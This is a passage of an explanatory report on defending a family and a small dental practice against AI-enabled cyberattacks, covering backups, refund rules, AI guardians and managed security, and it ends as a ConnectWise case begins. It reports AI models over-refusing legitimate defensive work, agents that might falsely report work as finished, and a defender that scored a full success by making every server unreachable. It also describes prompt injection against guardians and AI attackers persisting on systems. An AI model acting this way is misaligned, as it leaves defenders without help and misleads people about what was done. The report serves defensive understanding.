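Delays help most against fake emergencies. A family can agree not to send a large sum to a new account on the day someone first asks for it, and the practice can require a second person to approve such payments. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. But somebody who has spent weeks talking to a kind, attentive AI may be just as convinced after three days, so it helps to get a second opinion from another person, or perhaps from an AI that screens messages.

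### Malicious software

Some attacks trick the victim into installing a harmful program, perhaps disguised as a game or an invoice. App stores reduce this risk by checking programs before people can download them. In 2025, Google said it had found more than 50 times as much malware in Android apps from elsewhere on the internet as in apps from its own store. Google has a reason to exaggerate because it profits from the store, and its checks do miss some bad apps, but a difference that large is probably at least partly real.

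The next barrier is the sandbox, which confines a program to its own files and requires permission for anything else. Phones do this with every app. A malicious torch app on a phone can't normally read the banking app's data, but a malicious program on an ordinary laptop can often read everything its user can, including logins saved in the browser. The family therefore has good reason to bank on a phone or tablet with few apps. Anyone with a spare tablet could keep it just for banking.

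The practice can also give staff ordinary accounts instead of administrator accounts for daily work. According to the Center for Internet Security, in 83% of the incidents in which intruders gained greater powers over a system, they used excessive permissions, bad settings and stolen logins rather than a software flaw. The centre has some interest in this finding because it maintains a list of recommended settings, but the practice can set up separate accounts for free.

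AI agents weaken defences that rely on recognising malware more than those that restrict what programs can do. Antivirus programs partly rely on recognising files they have seen before, and a model can write a new version for every victim. A sandbox restricts a program without having to recognise it, although agents may find flaws in the sandbox. Updates can also carry malware if an attacker breaks into the company that writes them. *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, a post by an administrator of the internet forum LessWrong, predicts that such attacks will increase and advises programmers to wait a few days before updating the components they use. This conflicts with the advice to patch at once. Patching at once is still safer for phones and laptops from large companies, because known flaws are a much more common danger than poisoned updates from companies with large security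 teams.

### Backups and alerts

Some attacks will succeed anyway, and the harm they do then depends on measures that limit losses. A backup can reduce a ransomware attack from a disaster to a week's disruption, provided that the intruder can't delete the backup. Folders that synchronise with an online service are not a substitute, because the service may copy the damaged files too.

Proper online backup services are better, but the LessWrong administrator found no ordinary consumer service that would stop an intruder with the customer's login from deleting the backups immediately. Some storage can lock files for a fixed period, but setting it up takes some technical skill. Mass ransomware attacks on individuals haven't so far tried to delete these backups, and the administrator suspects criminals haven't found it worth the trouble. An AI agent that can read a screen and work out which backup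 service the victim uses would make deletion much less work. Requiring a code from an app on a separate phone, and never letting the computer remember the login, makes the backups harder for the agent to delete.

A drive kept unplugged in a drawer is safer because an agent can't reach it. One reader of the post suggests buying about five USB drives, writing the date on each and overwriting the oldest at each backup. With a backup every Sunday, the family would lose at most a week of photos and always have copies going back about a month. The older copies matter because an intruder may go unnoticed for days before doing damage. Only one drive is plugged in at a time, so an attack can destroy only that one.

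The practice can't risk losing a week of appointments, so it needs to make a copy every working day and set aside one drive a month. It should encrypt the drives in case someone steals them, and restore a few files now and then to check that the copies work.

The cheapest way to limit financial losses is to turn on bank alerts for every payment, which is free and takes minutes. The alerts don't prevent the first theft, but they can prevent a second and help the customer meet the deadlines in the refund rules.

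### Who bears a stolen payment

US federal rules limit how much people can lose when somebody else moves money out of their bank account. If a thief makes a transfer online without using a lost or stolen card, customers owe nothing as long as they report it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. After that, they can be liable, without limit, for further thefts that an earlier report would have prevented. For a lost or stolen card, customers owe at most $50 if they report the loss within two business days, and this can rise to $500 after that. The limit for credit cards is $50.

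These rules cover transfers that the customer didn't authorise. If a caller uses a cloned voice to persuade a grandmother to send $5,000 herself, the payment counts as authorised and the bank generally owes her nothing. If the caller instead gets her login details by fraud and makes the transfer, it counts as unauthorised and the bank has to refund it. This gives criminals with persuasive AI good reason to get customers to make the transfer themselves.

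British rules are more generous here. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money by bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. The rule covers only transfers between UK accounts, so it doesn't help someone who pays by cryptocurrency or sends money abroad.

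The two countries also treat small organisations differently. The American limits apply only to personal accounts, so a small organisation there depends mostly on its contract with the bank and on commercial law. The British refund rule covers charities with an income below £1 million a year and businesses with fewer than ten employees and a turnover of no more than €2 million.

A refund works equally well whether a person or an AI agent stole the money, and the victim needs no skill beyond noticing and reporting the loss. Refund rules are therefore unusually durable protection, but they only cover money and can't reverse other harms, such as the leak of a medical record.

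### Basic controls for small organisations

Governments have tried to condense this advice into short lists. The British scheme, Cyber Essentials, has five controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malware. Organisations that meet them can get a certificate. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the designers aimed to stop internet attacks that use publicly known tools, and left out other controls partly to keep costs down.

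The main evidence for the Cyber Essentials scheme comes from insurance. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister says that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without a certificate. She concludes that the government "can now prove" that the scheme improves security.

The comparison doesn't prove this, because organisations choose whether to get a certificate. Those that bother are probably more careful to begin with. Suppose ten in every 1,000 uncertified organisations make a claim each year, compared with 0.8 in every 1,000 certified ones. That is a 92% difference. But if the certified organisations are so careful that only two in 1,000 would have claimed without the scheme, the scheme itself has prevented just 60% of their claims. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real one.)

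The certified group is also very unusual. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that in early 2024 just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, about 0.6%, held a certificate. A fairer test would offer help with certification to a random selection of small firms and compare them with the rest. DSIT commissioned an evaluation in 2023 of whether the scheme was improving security and giving value for money, but a study of organisations that chose whether to certify can't fully separate the scheme's effect from existing differences between them.

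Cyber Essentials probably helps, since each of its controls blocks a route that real attackers use. Its assumptions hold fairly well for AI agents as long as they use known flaws and familiar techniques, as most criminals with AI still do. Its assumptions about timing hold less well, because it gives organisations 14 days to install important updates and the attacks on OpenEMR began within one day.

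### How much skill a fuller plan takes

Someone with the right training can go much further. A programmer who runs servers at home could put them on a private network that only the family's devices can join, so that strangers can't reach the servers even if they have flaws. A firewall on each laptop could require the user's approval whenever a program tries to contact the internet, which would make hidden malware easier to notice. Riskier programs could run in sandboxes.

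Each step takes more knowledge than it seems to. Linux alone offers several ways to sandbox a program, which vary in strength and in the work they require, and an experienced system administrator may have used only the simplest. A firewall that prompts the user about every connection is useful only if the user can tell normal connections from unusual ones. Hardware keys are easier, but they can't be copied, so the owner has to register a spare separately with every account and keep it somewhere safe. Someone who loses both keys and the paper recovery codes may be locked out for good.

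The practice manager could learn some of this, but the hours spent learning would count towards *C*, the cost of protection. A badly configured firewall might also stop the appointment system from working, which is the kind of loss the firewall was meant to prevent.

### One weekend

In one Saturday, the family could replace the router, put the television, printer, games console and doorbell on the new one's guest network, and set up passkeys on their email, Apple and Google accounts, with the recovery codes on paper in a drawer. The phones and laptops probably update themselves, but this is worth checking.

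On Sunday they could set up a password manager, turn on payment alerts and copy their photos to the first of several USB drives. They could also agree to hang up and call back whenever a caller asks for money, whoever it sounds like. This free step is the only part of the plan that everyone in the house has to remember.

After that weekend, the family would be much harder to rob through their own devices and accounts. They would have almost no extra protection against a data breach at a shop that holds their details, and hacking victims in England and Wales named company databases as the route more often than any other. A patient scammer could still win the trust of one of them, and attackers could still use flaws that have no patch yet.

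The practice has more to do, and it may have to pay someone to help with the X-ray computer. It should disconnect that computer from the internet and keep only the connection to the image store. The imaging supplier's remote access can stay off until the supplier calls to arrange a repair. The manager could then turn on automatic updates everywhere else, remove administrator rights that staff don't need, start daily backups and put a note by the phone reminding staff to ring a supplier before changing its bank details.

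Hardware keys are probably worth the money. Two for each of the nine staff, at an assumed £25 each, cost £450, or £90 a year if they last five years. If a ransomware attack would cost the practice £20,000, the keys pay for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of one by 0.45 percentage points, for example from 3% to 2.55%. In Verizon's data, 38% of small ransomware victims had compromised login details, and preventing half of those cases would lower a 3% chance by more than that. Passkeys on the staff's phones would give much the same protection for free, if the practice's software accepts them.

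Even with these measures, an intruder could still use a new flaw or a receptionist's mistake to reach the computers that hold several thousand patient records. The backups would let the practice reopen but wouldn't undo the theft of records. The old version of Windows would still be in use on a computer connected to the image store. Nobody would be watching for intruders once the manager went back to running the practice.

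## How a personal AI guardian would work, and how it could fail

A personal AI guardian would monitor one person's or household's messages, accounts and devices, and warn them or act for them when something looked wrong. Some families already have a human version. In his essay *Guardian Angels*, written between December 2025 and June 2026, Gwern Branwen describes repeatedly calling a great-aunt and finding her voicemail full, because she no longer trusted herself with scam calls and had her daughter screen everything.

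An AI guardian could do the daughter's job day and night and watch devices as well as calls. Phone makers and security companies sell parts of such a system, but the complete guardian is still a proposal.

### The working loop

A guardian collects information, judges whether it points to an attack, responds, and repeats the process. Suppose the dental practice gets an email saying its usual supplier has a new bank account. An ordinary filter would compare the email with known scams. A guardian that could read the practice's old emails and payments might also notice that the supplier has used the same account for six years and that this message came from a slightly different address. It could then warn the manager, or hold the next payment until someone has phoned the supplier.

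A guardian can judge threats better if it can see more of what happens on a user's devices. On a phone, it might read messages, listen to calls and check which apps the user has installed. On a laptop, it could look for strange logins or a program that is rewriting hundreds of files. On the router, it could see which addresses each device contacts, which would be useful even though it usually couldn't read what they send, because most apps and websites encrypt their traffic. A program that regularly checked the router's settings could also have detected when Russian intruders changed them.

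What the guardian may do matters as much as what it sees:

| Response | Example | Cost of a false alarm | What an attacker who controlled the guardian could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Mark a text message as a likely scam | A moment's attention | Keep quiet about a real attack |
| Delay | Hold a payment to a new account overnight | A late payment | Release a payment to a thief |
| Block | End a phone call | A missed call from the real bank | Cut the user off from the bank |
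| Repair | Change a password or a firewall setting | A locked account or a broken program | Take over the accounts and devices |

A guardian that can only send warnings is little help while its owner is asleep, but to make repairs itself, it would need the passwords and permissions that an attacker would most want.

### What people can buy in late 2026

Most products on sale warn about threats or block them, and most of them deal with scams. In October 2026, Google announced an optional Enhanced Protection mode for its Messages app (Simons, 2026, *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*). The mode uses Google's servers to detect scams, warns about links from unfamiliar numbers, and checks for malicious links with Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on a phone. Google also announced warnings about call forwarding, which a scammer can use to receive the victim's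 calls.

Other new Android features block steps that scams rely on. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes phones that end calls from people pretending to be the user's bank. Android will also hide banking details while someone shares their screen (Moon, 2026, *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages*). Since December, it has blocked access to its developer options, a menu meant for programmers, during calls with strangers (Kade, 2026, *Android December Scam Protections*). Scammers talk victims through changing the settings in this menu. The phone doesn't need to detect whether the caller is lying, because hardly anyone has a good reason to open the menu while talking to a stranger.

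Google doesn't expect ordinary users to manage every security tool it offers. Its Advanced Protection turns on a range of defences with one switch. In *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026), the company says it is moving more complex tools, such as a log of possible intrusions, into a separate set that people at higher risk can choose individually. The family is therefore unlikely to have to read intrusion logs.

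The phone also has to support these features. Google's Scam Detection for calls started on the Pixel 9 and reached Samsung's Galaxy S26 in 2026. *Scam Detection could be coming to Galaxy S27* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports signs in Samsung's software that some older flagship phones would get it too.

Security companies offer similar tools for other devices. Malwarebytes' *Best scam detection tools and software*, a comparison by a company that sells one of them, lists McAfee's automatic alerts, which start at $119.99 a year, and Bitdefender's free Scamio, which checks a message only when the user asks. Norton's checker inside ChatGPT works in much the same way. These on-demand checkers help only people who are already suspicious, and a good fake usually convinces its target.

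Trials of scam detectors have had mixed results, and they are too small to show how often the tools miss a scam. In KSL's *We tested 4 popular scam-detection apps. Here's what actually worked*, reporters showed four apps a phishing email. Norton's app flagged it, and the other three labelled it safe. A reviewer for Tom's Guide, in *I tried 3 AI-powered scam detectors to help keep me safe online*, found that Bitdefender's Scam Copilot caught all three sample scams but took nearly 30 seconds to check each one. Another reviewer, in *I thought this credit card alert was real*, found that Norton's ChatGPT checker was right every time except the first, when it had too little information.

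Testing laboratories have only recently begun to study this question. AV-Comparatives' *Mobile Security Review 2026* (2026) measured protection against malware and the effect on battery life. In July 2026 the laboratory Artifact Security published an evaluation, listed by the security-testing standards body AMTSO, of anti-scam tools from six companies. The test plan allowed each company to combine several of its products, so a free checker used alone may protect people less well than the combination.

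### How many false alarms people will put up with

McAfee advertises over 99% accuracy at detecting scam texts, according to PhoneArena's *McAfee rolls out a new tool to take on scams and deepfakes*. Attacks are rare among the messages people receive, so even a tool this accurate could flag more legitimate messages than scams.

If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a million messages contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless messages. A guardian that classifies 99% of each correctly would flag 99 of the attacks, but also 9,999 harmless messages, or about 100 for each attack it catches. A family that gets 200 messages a day would see about two false alarms a day and one real attack every seven weeks, and would probably stop reading the warnings long before the first seven weeks had passed.

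A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of these messages correctly. Buyers need to know both the share of attacks the tool catches and the share of harmless messages it flags.

Making the tool less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. McAfee's tool has three sensitivity levels. Suppose a similar tool, at its lowest setting, caught only 80% of attacks but flagged one harmless message in 1,000. The family's false alarms would fall from about 730 a year to 73, but the tool would miss one or two attacks a year instead of about one every 14 years.

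A better solution is to check fewer things. Most thieves eventually need the victim to send money or give up control of an account, so the guardian could check only payments to new accounts and password changes, rather than messages. Suppose the family does these things 100 times a year, and one is the result of an attack. A guardian with the same 99% accuracy would almost certainly flag that one and raise about one false alarm a year. Its alarms would be more reliable because attacks are 100 times as common among the things it now checks.

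The guardian could even ask for confirmation every time, without trying to recognise attacks. It would then ask 99 unnecessary questions for each useful one, about the same ratio as before. But two questions a week, asked when the user is already thinking about money or passwords, are much easier to tolerate than two alarms a day.

This arrangement doesn't stop an intruder who only wants to copy the practice's patient records. It is also weak if the user can confirm with one tap, because a user who believes the scammer will tap. Confirming should require a step that could reveal the lie, such as ringing the supplier on a number the user already had. The request to confirm should also appear on a separate device, in case the attacker controls the one the user is working on.

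### A guardian for hurried moments

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note, describes a guardian that steps in when people are about to do something they may regret. It would monitor a person's email, chats, documents and phone, keeping what it reads on the device where possible. Its detectors would look for financial, privacy and security risks, and for signs that the user is tired or in a hurry.

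Forethought had a wider range of mistakes in mind than falling for scams, and suggests starting with a tool that catches angry emails. But the idea suits scams well, because a scammer who invents an emergency is trying to rush the victim. A grandmother's message to her bank might look normal by itself, but the guardian could detect that she is writing it at an unusual speed for her, during a long call from an unknown number.

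Depending on the danger, the guardian might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give a full warning. If the user had agreed beforehand, it could also alert someone they trust, such as the great-aunt's daughter, in the few cases that need another person.

Forethought thinks every part of this is feasible, but expects it to be a major software project. People will switch off a guardian that isn't very reliable, because it would annoy them. They may also find it paternalistic. *The Human Layer as Primary Cyber Battlefield* (2026), a concept paper, makes a similar proposal with more emphasis on identity. It argues that because AI can imitate faces and voices, a defence should check whether several signs of a person's identity agree, and should interrupt coercive requests without taking over the user's decisions.

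### Prompt injection

To screen messages, a guardian has to read what attackers write. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in material an AI reads, and the AI follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. A scam email to the practice manager could therefore also contain instructions for the guardian.

*AgentRedBench* (2026) tested such attacks on agents connected to online services. Of the attacks that succeeded, 64.8% did so on the first attempt, so a guardian can't rely on earlier failed attempts to detect an attacker.

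One defence is to have a second AI model judge whether something is an injection. *CAITLYN* (2026) tried several of these judges on three sets of tests. On one set, almost no attacks got past them. On another, 1% to 3% did, and the judges also raised false alarms on 3% to 10% of the harmless tasks. On the third, 16% to 24% of the attacks succeeded. *CAITLYN* included the judges as a comparison for its own method and may not have tuned them as carefully. Still, the variation between sets is a good reason to distrust any product that advertises results from only one set of tests.

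The harm from a successful injection depends on what the guardian can do. An intruder on the family's laptop gets the laptop and its stored data, but someone controlling a guardian with full access could read every account, hide the bank's alerts and tell the family that a scammer is genuine. A guardian with millions of users would also attract attackers, as any popular program does, because one injection might work against every user.

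The safest design gives the part that reads messages very little power. It could warn the user and put a payment on hold, but only the user could release the payment, from another device. An attacker could still do harm by blocking warnings or causing false alarms and needless holds, but couldn't use the guardian to move money. This design also limits what the guardian can repair by itself while the user is asleep.

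### A model of one person

Branwen instead proposes a guardian that serves one person, a model trained to emulate that person's personality, values and preferences. An ordinary chatbot has to be useful to anybody, for almost any purpose. If some text tells it to email a list of passwords to Russia, there might be a user for whom that is a reasonable request. The guardian would treat a suspicious instruction the way its user treats a phishing email, as something written by a stranger. Branwen speculates that this would make prompt injection much harder.

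The guardian would train on the user's emails, chats and other writing. Whenever the user corrected it, it would also train on the correction so that it didn't repeat the mistake. It could consist of several slightly different models, and when they disagreed it would ask the user what to do. Over time the questions should fall to a few difficult ones a day. The guardian would screen all incoming messages and do much of the user's work, and Branwen is at least as interested in the work as in the screening.

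He thinks designers should plan for a guardian to cost more than $1,000 a month at 2026 prices. That is more than nearly any small target can afford for now, though he expects prices to fall. He would run it on tamper-proof rented servers that let users check what software is running. He thinks home computers are too slow and unreliable, and that a thief or a relative could access them. The prototype he describes is a writing tool trained on his own texts, so his idea about prompt injection remains untested.

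Knowing the user well should help the guardian spot requests that are out of character. But the best attacks ask for something ordinary, such as a supplier payment, which the practice makes every week. Knowing themselves doesn't reliably protect people from phishing either, and more than half the volunteers fell for it in one of the experiments described earlier. A very faithful copy of the practice manager might believe the same fake invoices as the manager. Branwen wants the guardian to share its user's values but take more care than the user does, and nobody has shown that training can copy a person's values without also copying how careful they are. A thief who stole the guardian could also use it as a model of the victim to practise attacks on.

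Readers of the essay also objected that most people's computers can't run the best models, while a rented server gives attackers one place to shut the guardian down or turn it against its user. They added that a guardian would have to keep up with the attackers' models. One reader had tried training models to match the reader's own behaviour, found the results heavily biased, and saw no way to tell a model that shares a person's goals from one that flatters them. This would be a serious flaw in a romance scam, where the victim badly wants to hear that the new partner is real.

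Others pointed out that people's wishes conflict. Someone addicted to sports betting wants to bet tonight and also wants to stop, and a guardian relying on a model of that person could act on either wish. A guardian might also correctly predict that its user will never finish a neglected project and delete it, even though the user would have wanted to keep it. Asking first would avoid this, but unless the guardian can reliably tell when it might be wrong, the user has to review everything.

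### Agents that defend computers

A guardian would also have to repair settings and shut out intruders, because screening messages would not stop an attacking agent that comes in through an unpatched router. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do this.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 contests between pairs of AI teams in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025). Each team had one agent to defend its own computer and another to attack the opponent's identical one. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and each contest lasted 15 minutes.

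| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the opponent's computer | 28.3% |
| Defending agent fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defending agent fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defending agent did both, and no intruder got in | 15.2% |

The defenders' lead of 54.3% to 28.3% is statistically significant, but fixing one flaw is a low standard, because the attacker may use another. Under the two stricter standards, defenders succeed less often than attackers, but the difference is not statistically significant. The two sides may still be unequal, because the results under the strictest standard are compatible with anything from a small lead for defenders to a lead of almost 30 percentage points for attackers.

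The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw and stopped a service from working, and people had to redirect them. The same mistake at the dental practice could lock the staff out of the appointment book.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), the defenders had more time and more power. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. On a network of six computers, about the size of the practice's, it captured all six target files when there was no defender. A defending agent on one server reduced this to four. One agent with administrator access to all six computers prevented every capture, with AI costs of $2.81 over an hour.

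On a network of 30 computers, the same arrangement cut the number of files the attacker captured from 20 to none, but the defender did so by making every server unreachable. The researchers scored the defence by counting captured files, so this was a complete success by their measure even though nobody could use the network.

Two larger networks were harder tests. On an imitation company network, the undefended attacker took over 11 computers in about four hours. Against a defender that also used Claude Opus 4.6, it took over six in 12 hours, but still gained control of the company's user accounts. The defender had changed the staff's passwords, but the monitoring system had recorded the new ones and was still protected only by its factory password. On the second network, which represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker took over nothing.

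The researchers summarise their results by saying that defenders held attackers to between 0% and 55% success. The 55% seems to come from dividing the six computers lost with a defender by the 11 lost without one. The range leaves out some worse results, including the attacker's four captures out of six against an agent on a single server.

It also leaves out a failure by alias2-mini, a small model that an organisation can run on its own equipment. Alias2-mini did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the networks of six and 30 computers. On the company network it lost 11 computers, as many as with no defender, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. It lost none on the second large network, but mostly because strong passwords and limits on login attempts were already in place. A small self-hosted model may therefore be enough to tighten settings on a simple network, but it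 didn't cope when the defence required judgement.

The defenders had a map of each large network, all its administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. The head start is realistic for a guardian, which the practice could install months before an attack. The map is less realistic, since few small organisations know everything connected to their network.

Alias Robotics, the company behind both studies, develops the software that ran the agents, so it has a commercial interest in the results. In *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), one of its researchers writes that the small model matched the larger one and detected an attacker ten times faster on a complex network. The small model lost 11 computers on that same network. He also reports that the company's defence system cut attackers' success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot, and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower,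 a device some families own. He accepts that a defending agent is itself a new target for attackers, and that today's agents still work under human supervision.

A system's built-in security controls can stop many AI attacks without a defending agent. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) measured how often AI attackers installed themselves on a system and stayed there. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40.6% of 128 tasks with these controls off and 13.3% with them on. No other model did better with the controls on. The attackers often mistook a blocked action for an ordinary error instead of looking for a way around the block.

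The practice might therefore get much of the benefit from an agent that runs once a month to turn on the right controls. At $2.81 a run, this would cost about $34 a year. An agent running all year at $2.81 an hour would cost about $24,600, though it would probably do less work, and so cost less, in quiet hours. A monthly agent wouldn't detect an intruder between runs, but it would need administrator access for only an hour a month.

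### When the model refuses to help

Agents that watch a system continuously can respond quickly. In *PocketAgents* (2026), defending agents contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials before any files left the network. They blocked the attacker 26 to 76 seconds after starting to investigate. In three of the five failures, the agent never started because the company that supplied the AI model rejected the request. Every trial involved a real attack, so the study did not measure how often such an agent would cut off a harmless program.

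AI companies train their models to refuse requests that might help an attacker, but defenders use many of the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students had made while defending computers in an American competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against attack). It was 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for reading logs.

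Explaining that the work was legitimate seemed to make the models refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these explanations, refusals of the same requests fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often claim to have permission.

The three models dated from 2024, and newer ones may refuse less, but the rejected requests in *PocketAgents* suggest that the problem persisted in 2026. Refusals are worse for a guardian than for a student, who can rephrase the question. Attackers with a retrained model don't face them. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail silently and report that it has finished, so the practice manager would believe that the X-ray computer was safe when nothing had changed.

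Zhuo and colleagues suggest developing attacking agents only inside closely audited test networks, then using the findings to train agents that can only defend. A guardian built this way would have less reason to refuse its owner's requests. But fixing a vulnerability usually requires knowing where it is, so it may be hard to keep such a model purely defensive.

### Whose side the guardian is on

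A guardian that never refuses could still serve someone other than its user. Branwen argues that today's chatbots serve the interests of the companies that own them, which make money from advertising and subscriptions. A guardian from an advertising company might stop criminals but let through a misleading offer from one of the company's advertisers. A company that sells guardians by subscription has a reason to raise too many alarms, since frequent alarms make the service seem worth paying for. These are suspicions based on incentives, and nobody has yet caught a guardian doing either. But users would find it hard to tell, because they rarely see the messages a guardian has removed. *The Human Layer as Primary Cyber Battlefield* cites the term "Fake Friend Dilemma" for the general problem of people trusting a supportive assistant whose interests may differ from theirs.

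The company can learn less about its users if the guardian analyses content on their own devices. McAfee says its tool scans content on the device. Google's Enhanced Protection does some of its analysis on Google's servers, which can run stronger models than a phone can. A family therefore has to choose between better judgement and more privacy.

Even a loyal guardian could weaken its user's judgement. If it removes nearly every fake message, the family will seldom see one and may assume that anything that reaches them is safe. Someone who doubted KSL's phishing email and checked it with one of the three apps that approved it would have been worse off than with no app. The guardian's questions also become less useful if people have been answering yes to them for two years.

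Suppose a caller who sounds like a parent's daughter asks for money. If the guardian tells the parent that the voice is genuine, the parent is relying entirely on the guardian being right. It is safer for the guardian to remind the parent to hang up and ring the daughter's saved number, because this maintains a habit that still works when the guardian is wrong or somebody else controls it.

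## What is gained and risked by handing security to a provider

The dental practice can also pay an outside company to protect its systems, an arrangement called managed security. The company has standing access to its customers' systems, so its staff can repair a computer at night or from another city. But an intruder who breaks into the company may get the same access to all its customers' systems at once.

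### Three kinds of provider

The family and the practice both rely on large platforms such as Google and Microsoft for email, storage and updates. A platform can usually read what it stores, block a login or lock an account. Its software filters phishing messages day and night, and its engineers repair flaws in its servers. But nobody there knows the practice well enough to tell whether a login at three in the morning is the receptionist working late or an attacker.

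Many small firms also hire an IT company, often called a managed service provider, to look after their computers. It installs a remote-management program on each machine, which lets its technicians install updates, open files, change passwords and run programs as an administrator. The contract determines whether any technicians are on duty overnight. These companies are usually small businesses themselves, according to ProPublica's *The New Target That Enables Ransomware Hackers to Paralyze Dozens of Towns*.

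A monitoring service looks for intruders using a program that reports which software is running on each computer and who has logged in. If something looks wrong overnight, an analyst or an AI agent can cut the computer off from the network or disable the account. The service doesn't normally install updates, so the practice's X-ray computer would still run its old version of Windows.

Prices are hard to compare because IT companies and monitoring services often don't publish them. In 2025, a Microsoft business plan with email, storage and security tools had a list price of $22 per user a month, or about $2,400 a year for nine people. In Burke (2026), *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, Dustin Bolander, who runs an IT company, says that IT companies charging $125 per client can't provide good security. If he means per employee per month, a common way to charge, the practice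 would pay $13,500 a year. Bolander would benefit if his competitors charged more, so his claim is weak evidence of what good security costs, but it suggests that some companies do charge about $125.

The $13,500 would also pay for printer repairs and setting up accounts for new staff, so it would be unfair to compare it only with losses from break-ins. Monitoring alone is much cheaper, at $1,800 a year for ten computers, assuming $15 per computer a month.

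### The case for delegating

A practice that closes at six on Friday and opens at eight on Monday leaves its computers unattended for 62 hours, and an attack could finish before staff return. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that one group using AI agents gained privileged access in under three hours in some attacks. A ransomware gang that Microsoft tracks has gone from first access to full encryption in under 24 hours, according to The Record's *China-linked hackers turning popular cybersecurity tool into ransomware launchpad, Microsoft warns*.

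A nine-person practice could not afford round-the-clock monitoring by itself, because keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. To use invented numbers, a monitoring company could employ five people at $80,000 a year each and split the $400,000 among 1,000 customers, who would each pay $400 a year. This example leaves out software, sales and profit.

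Human reviewers may be too slow, though. David Raissipour is the chief technology officer of ConnectWise, an American company that sells software to IT companies. He says in Kovar (2026), *ConnectWise CTO*, that people reviewing logs can't keep up with AI attacks because signs that used to build up over hours now appear in bursts lasting seconds. He had a reason to describe the attack as unusually hard to stop, since intruders had just broken into one of his company's services. If he is right, monitoring services will have to let software cut off computers without human approval, which carries the same risk of false alarms as an AI guardian.

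Platforms can also fix a flaw once for everyone. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that in 2025 they fully patched only 26% of the flaws on the American government's list of those that attackers exploit, taking a median of 43 days to do so. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in its own email servers, the practice avoids the delay it would face if it had to patch a server itself.

Evidence that monitored small firms lose less money is thin, and it comes from companies that sell the protection. Sophos' *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers* describes an attacker who got into an IT company's remote-management tool and used it to install ransomware on computers and steal data. The security company reports that its own software blocked the encryption on one customer's network. This shows that detection software can stop an attack that comes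 through a trusted provider, but one success reported by the seller doesn't show how often that happens.

IBM's yearly study of breach costs found that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. But IBM sells such tools, a saving that large must come from organisations much bigger than the practice, and those that invest heavily in security may be better run in other ways. Insurers could provide better evidence by comparing how many similar small firms with and without monitoring made a claim, and how much they claimed.

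### Kaseya, July 2021

Kaseya, an American company, made a remote-management program called VSA for IT companies. In April 2021, Dutch volunteer researchers privately told Kaseya about several flaws in it. Kaseya fixed some of them and was still working on others when a ransomware gang called REvil struck on Friday 2 July, just before a holiday weekend in the United States.

The gang used an unpatched flaw to take over VSA servers that IT companies ran, then used the servers to send those companies' customers a fake software update. The customers' computers accepted it because it came through the program that normally delivered their updates. The fake update turned off parts of Microsoft's antivirus protection and then encrypted the customers' files.

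Kaseya shut down its online version of VSA that day and told IT companies to switch off their servers. By then the gang had reached about 60 of Kaseya's direct customers and, through them, around 1,500 other businesses. Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain that had no contract with Kaseya, closed most of its roughly 800 shops because a supplier that used VSA managed its tills.

REvil demanded $70 million for a key that would unlock every victim's files. Kaseya released a patch on 11 July. About ten days later it obtained a working key, which it passed on to victims. A small firm without backups therefore went nearly three weeks without its files.

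The victims also had to compete for help, whereas a practice attacked alone would have had its IT company's full attention. Chris Bisnett of the security company Huntress told ProPublica, in an article about earlier attacks of this kind, that an IT company could repair 50 locked computers but not thousands at once with every customer calling. This makes it more likely that somebody pays the ransom.

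### CrowdStrike, July 2024

A provider can cause the same kind of damage without any attacker. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that watches computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a faulty file to Windows computers running the program. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many couldn't start up properly to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

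Most small businesses didn't use CrowdStrike, but some of their suppliers did. Many doctors' surgeries in England lost access to appointments and patient records because the failure hit the company that ran their record system. A dental practice in the same position would have been unable to use its appointment book, just as in a ransomware attack, whatever precautions it had taken.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files to a few computers first. This limits the damage from a mistake, but most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack. Faster attackers make that wait more dangerous, so AI could push security companies back towards sending updates to everyone at once.

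### ConnectWise, October 2026

The best-documented recent attack on a provider to small firms involved AI agents. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service needs standing permission to enter each customer's Microsoft 365 account so that it can copy their emails and files.

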